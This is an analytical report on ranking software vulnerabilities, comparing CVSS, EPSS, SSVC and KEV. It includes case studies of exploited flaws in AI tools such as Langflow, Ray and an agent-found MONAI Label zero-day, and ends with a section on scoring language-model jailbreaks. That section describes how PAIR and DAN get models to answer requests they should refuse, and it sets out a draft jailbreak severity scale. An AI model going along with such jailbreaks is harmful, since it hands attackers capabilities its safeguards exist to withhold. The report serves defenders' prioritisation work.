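The main drawback is that many different flaws end up in the same category. Of the 72 combinations in CERT/CC's patching tree, 42 lead to "scheduled", including 36 of the 48 with no evidence of active attacks. Most flaws have no such evidence, so a large part of the queue could be marked "scheduled". Koscinski and colleagues compared scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found that so many shared a few categories that it was difficult to choose among them. The tree also doesn't account for how long each repair takes.

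Even without arithmetic, whoever builds the table has to weigh one factor against another, for instance by deciding whether active attacks on a minor system should come before a possible attack on a vital one. Spring and colleagues called their original trees an "informed hypothesis" and invited others to test them. A team with rough loss estimates could use a tree to pick out the emergencies, then rank the flaws in the crowded "scheduled" category by expected loss removed per hour of work.

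## What head-to-head tests of the two rankings show

Researchers have tested rankings by checking which flaws attackers later exploited. Most of these tests compare CVSS with EPSS. EPSS estimates only the probability of exploitation and leaves out the other factors in expected loss, exposure and impact, so the tests show how much probability alone improves on severity.

The choice matters because the two scores pick out very different flaws. Koscinski and colleagues ranked their 600 Microsoft flaws by CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, and only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* found only moderate correlations between CVSS and EPSS for the software in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. Neither result shows which ranking is better, because that requires a record of what attackers did.

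### Coverage, efficiency and effort

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 20 of them. The team fixes 100 flaws, which include 10 of the 20. Three measures describe how well it chose:

- **Effort** is the share of all flaws that the team fixes, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Coverage** is the share of exploited flaws that the team fixes, here 10 out of 20, or 50%.
- **Efficiency** is the share of the team's fixes that went to exploited flaws, here 10 out of 100, or 10%.

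A team can raise coverage by fixing more flaws. If it fixed all 1,000, coverage would reach 100%, but efficiency would drop to 2%. A fair comparison therefore holds either effort or coverage equal for both rankings. As a baseline, a team that picks 10% of its flaws at random can expect to cover about 10% of the exploited ones.

### Tests against attack sensors

An early test, Allodi and Massacci's *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), checked whether a high CVSS severity score was a risk factor for exploitation. It took flaws from the security company Symantec's records of real attacks and applied the case-control method that medical researchers used to link smoking to lung cancer. Fixing a flaw just because it had a high score reduced risk by a negligible amount. Public exploit code was a somewhat better reason to fix a flaw, and the sale of an exploit on the black market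 was a much better one.

Ten years later, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* compared CVSS with version 3 of EPSS at equal effort. It cites research showing that companies fix about 15% of their open flaws in a month, so each method selected about 15% of all CVEs, or 28,000 flaws. The scores dated from 1 December 2022, and a flaw counted as exploited if sensors recorded any attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. The CVSS selection included a third of the exploited flaws, and the EPSS selection included nine-tenths.

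When version 4 came out in March 2025, Empirical Security published a similar test at equal coverage:

| Test | Flaws selected | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, equal effort | CVSS 9.1 or above | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| | Highest EPSS scores | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Version 4, equal coverage | CVSS 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| | Highest EPSS scores | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

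In the second test, a team using CVSS would have to fix about 121,000 of 239,000 flaws to cover roughly 7,000 exploited ones, while a team using EPSS would have to fix about 14,000 to cover roughly the same number. The CVSS result is not far above chance, since fixing a random half of the flaws would cover about half of the exploited ones.

These differences are large, but the test conditions favor EPSS. Its builders ran both tests, and the outcomes came from the same sensors that supply its training data. The tests also covered flaws of every age, and EPSS has more information about old flaws than new ones, so a team deciding what to do about last month's flaws has a harder problem.

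### A test on new flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested the two scores on that harder problem. They used archived data to work out what a defender could have known 30 days after each flaw's publication:

1. They took the CVEs that the National Vulnerability Database published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, and a second group from January to March 2026. They removed withdrawn CVEs and any that were already in KEV by day 30.
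2. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood on day 30.
3. They selected the top 5% of each group by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS.
4. They counted how many of the flaws that CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days were on each list.

| | 2025 group | Early 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV listings | 40 | 11 |
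| On the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| On the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| On both lists | 2 | 2 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would include, on average, about two of the 40 listings in the first group and about half a listing in the second, so both scores beat chance in both groups.

EPSS did much better than CVSS in 2025 and slightly worse in early 2026, though the second difference could easily be chance. In 2025, 14 of the later listings were only on the EPSS list and three were only on the CVSS list. If the methods were equally good and the listings independent, a split at least that uneven would happen a little over 1% of the time. In early 2026, the split was two to one in favour of CVSS. Martinuz and Ceravolo did no significance tests because they had not modelled how the flaws might depend on each other.

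A team that worked through both 2025 lists would deal with 3,570 different flaws and still miss 21 of the 40 later listings. Adding the CVSS list wasn't clearly a better use of time than going further down the EPSS ranking. The top 10% by EPSS, which is 3,837 flaws, included 20 of the 40, compared with 19 for the two lists together.

The test also leaves out the flaws that CISA listed quickly. By day 30, 92 flaws in the 2025 group were already in KEV, more than twice as many as joined it over the next 180 days. This fits the finding in Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) that CISA typically takes about nine days to list a newer flaw. A team doesn't need either score for a flaw it can look up in KEV, but a team that decides before day 30 has to rank some of these flaws before they are listed. Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test at day 7, when the 2025 EPSS list included 23 of 60 later listings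 and the CVSS list included 14. In early 2026, the EPSS list included six of 16 and the CVSS list five.

Both groups predate version 5 of EPSS, so the results may understate how well the current model does.

### The ties at 9.8

The CVSS counts depend heavily on an arbitrary choice about how to break ties. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored above 9.8 and went on the list first. That left 1,678 places for the 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8, and CVSS gives no reason to prefer one of these to another. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the places in order of publication, oldest first.

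To see how much this mattered, they calculated the lowest and highest counts that any way of breaking the tie could produce. They call these the capture bounds. Suppose the flaws above the tie include *a* later listings, the *T* tied flaws include *q*, and *r* places remain. Then:

lowest = *a* + max(0, *r* − (*T* − *q*))

highest = *a* + min(*r*, *q*)

The count is lowest if the places go first to flaws that CISA never listed, and highest if they go first to listed flaws. For 2025, *a* is 3, *T* is 3,743, *q* is 6 and *r* is 1,678, so the bounds are 3 and 9. The actual count was 5, and a random draw from the tied flaws would give 5.7 on average.

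Even the highest count, 9, is well below the 16 on the EPSS list. A team that ranked by CVSS and broke every tie perfectly would still have done worse than one that ranked by EPSS alone.

In early 2026, CVSS could have caught between 1 and 5 of the flaws that were later listed, depending on how ties in its scores were broken, while EPSS caught 3. Tied flaws filled 589 of the 758 places in the CVSS selection, and the tie-breaking rule gave those places to flaws published by 11 February. Three of the four later-listed flaws in the tie were published by then, which brought the CVSS count to 4. Choosing among the tied flaws at random would have given CVSS an average count of 2.6, slightly below EPSS. CVSS therefore came out ahead because of a date rule that has nothing to do with severity.

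The result also depends on how many flaws a team can handle. With 1% of the 2025 flaws, the EPSS list included eight flaws that were later listed and the CVSS list included five. But the CVSS count could again have been anywhere from three to nine depending on how ties were broken, so CVSS could have come out ahead. With 10%, EPSS led 20 to 9, and no tie-break could have changed the order. EPSS has few ties because it publishes much finer probabilities, and at most 19 flaws shared the score at the cutoff.

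A team could avoid choosing by accepting every flaw tied at 9.8, but its 2025 list would then double to 3,984 flaws.

CVSS was also at a disadvantage because about 18% of the 2025 flaws had no usable CVSS score by day 30, and the test placed them last. The missing scores don't explain the gap, since EPSS still led by 12 to 5 among flaws that had both scores. Organisations other than NIST provided most of the CVSS scores in both groups. When Martinuz and Ceravolo discarded those scores, the CVSS count fell from five to one in 2025 and from four to zero in early 2026.

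CVSS lists were also less stable than EPSS lists, even though EPSS scores change daily. Between day 7 and day 30, about a quarter of the 2025 CVSS list changed, compared with 13.5% of the EPSS list. Organisations publish new CVSS scores during those weeks, and one organisation's score can replace another's. CVE-2025-68613 dropped off the list this way when its score went from 9.9 to 8.8.

### Whether EPSS scores were too low

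Koscinski and colleagues came to a much less favourable conclusion, that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of exploitation. For each of the 1,226 flaws then in KEV, they looked up the EPSS score at the start of every month before CISA listed the flaw. Only 244 (19.9%) had reached 50% in any of those months. Another 275 had no score before they were listed.

A 50% threshold is a poor test of a model that predicts rare events. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 flaws a 30% chance of exploitation and another 9,900 flaws a 0.1% chance. Attackers would probably exploit about 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. None of those 40 flaws would score above 50%, so the model would fail the test. Yet the 100 flaws with the higher score, just 1% of the total, would include about three-quarters of the exploited ones, and a team could fix those first.

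The test also includes only flaws that turned out to be exploited, so a useless model that gave every flaw a 60% chance of exploitation would pass it perfectly. To judge the 50% threshold, Koscinski and colleagues would also have needed to count the flaws that scored above 50% but never reached KEV.

The same problem affects their evidence for CVSS. Of the 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 were in KEV, and 12 of those had CVSS scores of 7 or above. But CVSS put more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands, so high scores for the exploited ones are not very informative. EPSS put only four flaws in its top three bands. It scored nine of the 13 exploited flaws below 10% and had no score for three.

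Part of the criticism still holds, however. EPSS can give high scores when it has enough information. In the December 2022 test, the flaws that scored 36% or more were only 3.5% of all CVEs, but they included two-thirds of those that sensors detected attackers trying to exploit. Many KEV flaws didn't score that high before they were listed, and many would have missed a much lower threshold too. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) examined 245 flaws that CISA added to KEV in 2025. About 17% had no EPSS score when a defender would have needed one, and only about a third of the 245 scored 1% or more. The post's figures are rough and not entirely consistent, but they support the same conclusion as the 21 flaws that Martinuz and Ceravolo found on neither list. Barracuda likewise found that EPSS gave the earlier warning in only about a fifth of cases.

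A model's estimates can be right on average across 300,000 flaws and still be too low for a small group, such as new flaws that skilled attackers use quietly against a few targets. EPSS is therefore better for ordering a backlog than for early warning of an attack.

### Combining the scores, with hindsight

Each source misses some exploited flaws, so an obvious idea is to combine the sources. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) tested a rule that selects a flaw if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it is either in KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%. The test covered 28,377 flaws from April 2022 to April 2023. Security companies had publicly reported attacks on 90 of them.

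| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws included (of 90) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or above | 16,182 | 81 | 0.5% |
| EPSS 8.8% or above | About 900 | 44 | 4.9% |
| In KEV | About 105 | 78 | 74.3% |
| Combined rule | About 850 | 77 | 9.1% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto emphasise that the combined rule is 18 times as efficient as CVSS. But KEV alone included one more exploited flaw than the combined rule and took about an eighth of the work.

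Shimizu and Hashimoto also report that combining KEV and EPSS finds 48 exploited flaws that "neither method would capture individually". But KEV captured 41 of them and EPSS captured the other seven, so a team that already used KEV would gain only seven. The CVSS condition then removed eight exploited flaws from the combined list, and Shimizu and Hashimoto thought it may have been wrong to drop two of them.

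Hindsight probably explains much of KEV's success. The KEV and EPSS data both date from 30 April 2023, the last day of the study period. If attackers exploited a flaw in June 2022 and CISA listed it in July, the listing counts as a success, even though it came too late to prevent the first attacks.

EPSS scores recorded after a flaw is listed in KEV can reflect the same hindsight. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* tracked a small set of KEV flaws and found that the median change in EPSS was 121 times larger after the listing than before it. Anyone who looks up a score after the listing will therefore see a much better prediction than defenders had at the time. The table's results are best read as a measure of how well the sources agree about known attacks.

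Two tests from 2026 also use flaws that were already in KEV. *KEVGraph* ordered repairs to a set of JavaScript packages that contained five KEV flaws. Ranking by EPSS put one of the five first, while ranking by CVSS put 17 other repairs ahead of all five. *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* started with 420 flaws in the highest CVSS class and used evidence of exploitation to cut them to 103, keeping all 84 that were in KEV. Both results confirm that severity can't pick out the exploited flaws among many with high scores. They provide little evidence about prediction, since a team could have found the same flaws by looking them up in KEV.

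### How the choice of outcome affects the result

The tests use records of exploited flaws that differ greatly in size. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, counted 1,513 flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue in February 2026 and 4,599 in VulnCheck's. The EPSS sensors recorded attempts to exploit about 12,000 flaws in a single month.

A rule's coverage depends on which record of attacks it is tested against. In the December 2022 test, KEV covered 5.9% of the flaws that sensors recorded attackers trying to exploit. In Shimizu and Hashimoto's test, it covered 86.7% of the flaws in security companies' reports. CISA draws on similar reports for KEV, so the higher figure partly reflects agreement between related sources. EPSS scores of 8.8% or more covered 82% of the flaws in the sensor records and 49% of those in the companies' reports. For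 CVSS scores of 7 or more, the figures were 82% and 90%.

Tests against sensor records favour EPSS because the model is trained on such records, so its score doesn't drop when it fails to predict attacks that the sensors miss. Akhoundali and colleagues suggest that the missed attacks may include those that need physical access, which are harder to detect than attacks over a network.

KEV provides a more independent test, as long as researchers use only scores from before a flaw was listed. It might still favour CVSS slightly if investigators look harder for attacks on high-severity flaws. The KEV date is the date CISA listed the flaw, which may be long after the attacks began.

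EPSS still did better than CVSS for the same effort by all of these records except the 11 listings in early 2026. Its lead is smaller and less certain when measured by KEV than by EPSS's own sensors. The share of selected flaws that count as exploited changes even more. In the version 4 test, 47% of the flaws EPSS selected were exploited by the sensors' definition. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, only 0.83% of the flaws on the 2025 EPSS list later entered KEV, compared with 0.26% for CVSS. The 47% is therefore a poor guide to how many repairs will prevent a serious attack.

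### Exploited flaws are not losses

These tests all weight every exploited flaw equally. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* left the number and spread of attacks on each flaw to future work. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave each method the same number of flaws, though some may take much longer to fix than others.

Weighting the flaws by loss could change the result. In the 2025 group, 14 later listings were only on the EPSS list and three were only on the CVSS list. If the three caused 4.7 times as much loss on average as the 14, the two lists would have been equally valuable. That ratio is modest, since the 95th percentile loss in Cyentia's data is 53 times the median. A single flaw that let criminals into thousands of companies could make either list the more valuable one.

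Tests that count flaws may undervalue severity. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) comes closest to a weighted test, because it uses the number of attacks that Symantec recorded on each flaw. Attackers exploited flaws with a high CVSS impact rating several orders of magnitude more often than those with a low one. A severity ranking might therefore prevent a larger share of attacks than its coverage of flaws suggests. But the number of attacks doesn't measure loss, since many attacks fail and the damage from successful ones varies greatly. The study also predates the current versions of both scores.

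No published comparison of CVSS and EPSS appears to weight its results by what the attacks cost. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 studies of ways to rank flaws. The studies tested their methods with controlled experiments (33), case studies (27), simulations (13) and interviews (6). The survey doesn't list comparison with actual losses among these test methods.

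A ranking by full expected loss is even harder to test, because exposure and impact differ between organisations. Researchers would need records from many organisations that show which flaws each one had, what it fixed and when, which flaw each attacker used, and how much the attack cost the organisation. Koscinski and colleagues call for data on the actual impact on affected organisations, which would show what attacks cost them.

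## Software flaws in AI tools that attackers have exploited

Many bugs in the programs that companies use to build and run AI systems have CVEs, scores and KEV listings. These records can be used to work out how each ranking would have treated a flaw before anyone knew of attacks on it. In three of the five cases below, the attacks began before EPSS could have scored the flaw.

### n8n: selected by both rankings, then by one

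n8n is an open-source program for automating tasks that involve several applications, often including an AI model. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68613*, this flaw lets someone who already has an n8n account run their own code on the server, which can give them control of the whole installation.

The flaw became public on 19 December 2025. Seven days later it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 3.5%, and Martinuz and Ceravolo found that both rankings put it in the top 5% of new flaws. By day 30, its EPSS score had risen to 63.8%, but NIST had scored it 8.8 on CVSS. The researchers gave NIST's score precedence, so the flaw dropped out of the top 5% by CVSS.

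The 30-day mark was 18 January 2026. The first public report of attacks seems to be the security company Akamai's February report on malware targeting n8n. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 11 March. A team using the EPSS ranking would have had the flaw near the top of its list throughout. A team using CVSS would have needed to fix it in the first few weeks. A team that fixed only flaws with EPSS scores above 10% would have skipped it on day 7, when its score was 3.5%, even though that score put it in the top 5% of flaws.

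The two CVSS scores probably differ because one counts the flaw as changing scope and the other doesn't. Under the v3.1 formula, a network flaw that needs an ordinary account and gives complete control scores 9.9 if the scope changes and 8.8 if it doesn't. The assessors Wunder and colleagues tested agreed less on scope than on any other question.

Severity was also little help in choosing among n8n's own flaws. WASOC's *N8N Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, lists three flaws, two scored 9.9 and one scored 10.0. The first n8n flaw to enter KEV was one of the two scored 9.9. Teams didn't need to choose among the three, though, because upgrading to version 1.122.0 fixed them all.

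### Langflow: five days, then twenty hours

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Its makers fixed a serious flaw with the release of version 1.3.0 around the end of March 2025. The release notes didn't identify the change as a security fix (Ullrich, 2025, *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*), so users who read them had no reason to update quickly.

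The CVE appeared on 7 April with a CVSS score of 9.8, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). Ullrich reported attempts to exploit the flaw five days later, and CISA listed it in KEV on 5 May. Its EPSS score has since reached about 100%, but that later figure doesn't show how high the score was during those five days in April.

Attackers tried to exploit the second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, even sooner. Like the first, it let an attacker without an account run code on the server. Langflow's maintainers published a security advisory on the evening of 17 March 2026. Within hours, the security company Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers, and it saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw about 20 hours after the advisory (Sysdig, *CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). Nobody had published exploit code, so the attackers had apparently worked from the advisory. Attacks on decoys show how fast attackers moved,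 but not how many real users lost anything.

The record for CVE-2026-33017 came out on 20 March, two days after the first attempt to exploit the flaw, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). EPSS scores only published CVEs, so a team that waited for a score would not have acted before that attempt. The advisory had already described the flaw as critical, and its CVSS score was 9.8 under v3.1 and 9.3 under v4.0. CISA listed the flaw on 25 March.

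The flaw's EPSS score was still only 23% on 22 May and 25% on 5 June, more than two months after the KEV listing. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) lists a score of 98% for 19 June. Version 5 of EPSS had replaced version 4 four days earlier, which probably explains most of the increase. The 25% score was adequate for ranking, since it was in the 96th percentile. But a team that used it to calculate expected loss would have got about a quarter of the amount it would get two weeks later, although the danger had not obviously changed.

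### Ray: a flaw that its maker disputed

Ray is a framework for spreading AI work across many computers. In November 2023 Anyscale, the company that maintains it, disclosed five flaws and fixed four. According to TechTarget, Anyscale disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, saying it was a feature that needed no fix. Ray doesn't require a login, so anyone who can reach it can run code on it. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray's documentation says to use it only in a strictly controlled network.

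Attackers were already using the flaw in September 2023, two months before the disclosure, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*. The security company Oligo made this public in March 2024, when it reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers open to the internet. Anyscale then released a tool that lets users check whether their own servers are open to the internet, according to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024).

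The Ray flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, so a severity ranking should have put it near the top from late 2023. But Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains that most static scanning tools didn't report the flaw, because it was disputed. Teams that relied only on those tools couldn't have ranked it correctly by any method.

Anyscale and Oligo were in effect disagreeing about exposure. Few attackers can reach Ray on a closed network, so the expected loss there is small, but anyone can take over a server on the open internet. The label "critical" is therefore misleading for closed networks, and "not a flaw" is dangerous for exposed servers. Users have to find out which case applies to them, and many evidently haven't. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a new wave of attacks through the same flaw in November 2025. By then more than 230,000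 Ray servers were open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of Oligo's first report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*.

### MONAI Label: a flaw that AI agents found

The newest case is a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the software's makers know about it. In September 2026, an attacker instructed AI agents to take control of servers at several East Asian universities. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the campaign, which lasted about 48 hours and mostly failed. The agents spent 16 hours on one university's database without success. Another server ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. The agents found and used an unknown flaw in the tool in about 11 minutes, and went on to gain full control of the server.

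Amazon discovered the attacker's server on 10 September and published its report on 20 November. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 23 November and gave federal agencies three days to patch it. For more than two months, other users of MONAI Label were at risk from a flaw that had no public score.

### Which ranking would have been in time

| Flaw | Made public | First known attack | Ranked near the top in time by |
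|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | 19 December 2025 | Reported February 2026 | Both on day 7, EPSS alone on day 30 |
| Langflow, 2025 | 7 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | CVSS; EPSS uncertain |
| Langflow, 2026 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | Severity only |
| Ray | November 2023 | September 2023 | Neither |
| MONAI Label | 20 November 2026 | September 2026 | Neither |

Severity did better in these cases than in the large tests, because an assessor can rate it on the first day. That matters most for the 2026 Langflow flaw. KEV listings came late in every case. CISA added the two Langflow flaws 23 and 7 days after the first known attempts to exploit them, and the MONAI Label flaw more than ten weeks after the attack.

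Attackers usually take longer than this. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that, of the period's 495 newly exploited flaws, attackers had used 23% before publication or within a day of it, and another 15% within the following month. For the rest, a team would have had time to wait for a better estimate.

A team can roughly estimate expected loss without waiting for EPSS. On the evening of the 2026 advisory, a team could have found that its Langflow server was open to the internet and held valuable passwords, and that the attack needed no account. Almost any plausible probability of attack would then have put the flaw at the top of the list. CISA's June 2026 directive works in much the same way. Its three-day deadline for such flaws would have been soon enough for the first Langflow flaw but too late for the second.

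Reducing exposure would have helped in all five cases, including the two where neither ranking could have helped. Putting a server behind a firewall or a separate login takes much less work than most upgrades and also protects against flaws nobody has found yet. It protects less against people who already have access, which matters for the n8n flaw because an attacker needs an account to exploit it.

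### Why AI tools are hard to score

AI tools often store the keys to other systems. Sysdig notes that people set up Langflow with keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, as well as database passwords, so an attacker who takes over one server may get into all of those services and databases. Gateways, which pass requests to models from several companies, hold similar keys. One of them, LiteLLM, is among the products covered in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

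CVSS scores barely reflect damage to other systems. The v4.0 assessment of the second Langflow flaw rates that damage as low, and the flaw scores 9.3, the same as an equivalent flaw that harms no other system. Suppose one company runs Langflow as a demonstration with no stored keys, and an attack would cost it $2,000 in staff time. Another has connected Langflow to a customer database, and an attack would cost it $600,000. If each has a 10% chance of a successful attack this year, the expected losses are $200 and $60,000, but the base score is the same for both.

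Default settings can increase the risk. Langflow came with automatic login switched on, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours*, and the vulnerable part of the program was open to anonymous visitors by design. Sysdig adds that data science teams install many of these tools themselves and may not patch them as promptly as an IT department would. An organisation may not have the tool on its inventory, and would then appear to have no exposure.

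Rapid adoption makes old exposure figures unreliable, as the growth in open Ray servers shows. It also makes a product more attractive to attackers before EPSS has much past data to draw on. This may partly explain the n8n flaw's score of 3.5%, although most week-old flaws score low. When the second Langflow flaw appeared, however, attackers had been exploiting the first for almost a year, and a team could reasonably have treated that as a warning about the product.

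### What five exploited flaws cannot show

These flaws are in the table because attackers exploited them, which makes severity look like a better predictor of exploitation than it is. The n8n flaw started at 9.9, and the Langflow and Ray flaws score 9.8, but so do thousands of flaws that attackers have not exploited. Of the 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 in the 2025 group that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied, CISA later added six to KEV, or about one in 620. That count excludes flaws that CISA listed within the first 30 days, as it did with both Langflow flaws. Even if all 92 of the group's early listings had also scored 9.8, fewer than 3% of the flaws with that score would have reached KEV.

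In the terms used for the larger tests, a set of exploited flaws gives some idea of a ranking's coverage but none of its efficiency. The coverage is hard to interpret without knowing how the other flaws in AI tools score. Four flaws chosen at random would all be critical once in 256 tries if a quarter of the flaws were critical, but almost a third of the time if three-quarters were.

The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Amazon learned of the MONAI Label flaw because the attacker had left the agents' full history on a server that anyone on the internet could read without logging in. A more careful attacker might still be using the flaw. Sysdig and Oligo, which reported the Langflow and Ray attacks, sell products that detect such attacks, so they have a reason to look for them in AI tools and publicise what they find.

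The cases also cannot show that attackers prefer AI tools to other software. VulnCheck describes AI products as a growing target, but website content management systems accounted for a third of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*.

A fair test would start with every flaw in a group of AI tools, record each one's scores on a fixed day after publication, and only then check which ones attackers had exploited. There are enough flaws to try this, since Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counts 96 CVEs for Flowise alone, a tool much like Langflow. But at VulnCheck's general rate of 1.4%, only one or two of those would have been exploited, so researchers would need to pool dozens of such products to tell which ranking better identifies the flaws attackers use.

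## Ranking jailbreaks

Jailbreaks rarely get CVEs, so developers can't use EPSS to rank them and need another method. Researchers first tried the existing scales, and companies have since designed new ones.

### What CVSS does with jailbreaks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied four existing scales, including CVSS and SSVC, to 56 published attacks on language models. Sixteen of the attacks were jailbreaks, of which eight were "white-box" (the attacker uses the model's internal workings) and eight were "black-box" (the attacker only sends prompts). Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated every attack. The researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning behind them.

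Some of the study's printed CVSS scores don't follow from its own ratings. For the black-box jailbreaks, the v3.1 formula gives lower scores in three cases:

| Jailbreak | Confidentiality / integrity | Printed score | Score by the formula | SSVC outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy attack | Low / low | 6.5 | 6.5 | Immediate |
| PAIR | Low / high | 8.2 | 8.2 | Scheduled |
| DAN | Low / low | 6.5 | 6.5 | Immediate |
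| Simple adaptive attack | Low / none | 7.2 | 5.8 | Immediate |
| PAL | Low / none | 7.2 | 5.8 | Immediate |
| GCQ | Low / none | 5.4 | 3.7 | Scheduled |
| IRIS | Low / high | 7.1 | 7.1 | Immediate |
| Tastle | Low / high | 8.2 | 8.2 | Immediate |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the scores vary too little to distinguish one attack from another. With the arithmetic corrected, the black-box scores vary more than they reported, from 3.7 to 8.2, but the differences have little to do with how dangerous the attacks are. PAIR uses one model to write and refine prompts against another, while DAN is a family of role-play prompts that spread online. Both get a model to answer requests it should refuse. PAIR scores higher only because the raters called its effect on integrity high and DAN's low. SSVC ranks DAN above PAIR.

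The raters also contradicted themselves. On the OWASP Risk Rating, another of the four scales, they gave PAIR 8 out of 10 for harm to confidentiality and 1 for harm to integrity. On CVSS, they rated its confidentiality impact low and its integrity impact high. If the CVSS ratings had followed the OWASP ones, with high confidentiality impact and no integrity impact, PAIR would have fallen from 8.2 to 7.5, and PAL would have risen from 5.8 to 8.6 and overtaken it.

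The researchers' checking may have added to the problem. GPT-4o first answered that white-box jailbreaks affect only confidentiality, then changed its answer after the researchers asked a leading question about integrity. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than these 2024 models, but even a perfect assessor would struggle to find the right CVSS answers for a jailbreak.

### Where the harm falls

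Suppose a fraudster uses a jailbreak to get persuasive messages and uses them to cheat a pensioner out of $20,000. None of the developer's data has leaked, nobody has altered the model, and the service is still running. A strict assessor would rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as "none", so the jailbreak would score 0.

An assessor who thinks a CVSS score of 0 is absurd for a jailbreak has to stretch a definition, perhaps by treating the forbidden answer as leaked information or the model's misbehaviour as damage to its integrity. Different assessors will stretch different definitions. The CVSS vector also doesn't record what the attacker asked for, so a jailbreak that produces an insulting poem can get the same score as one that produces working malware.

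Expected loss doesn't have this problem, as long as the developer counts the pensioner's $20,000 in the impact.

### Cyber Jailbreak Severity

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak led to the suspension of two of Anthropic's models. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon researchers had reportedly got Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. Anthropic called the case borderline, and in its tests weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations.

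After the government lifted the controls, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to score jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and an assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
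|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill a working attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
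| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting models. A jailbreak can therefore be very useful to professional hackers but hard for them to operate. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs hacking expertise to pick out the parts that work.

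If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes published examples, which include a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a tutorial-level example of a common database attack, rated CJS-0.

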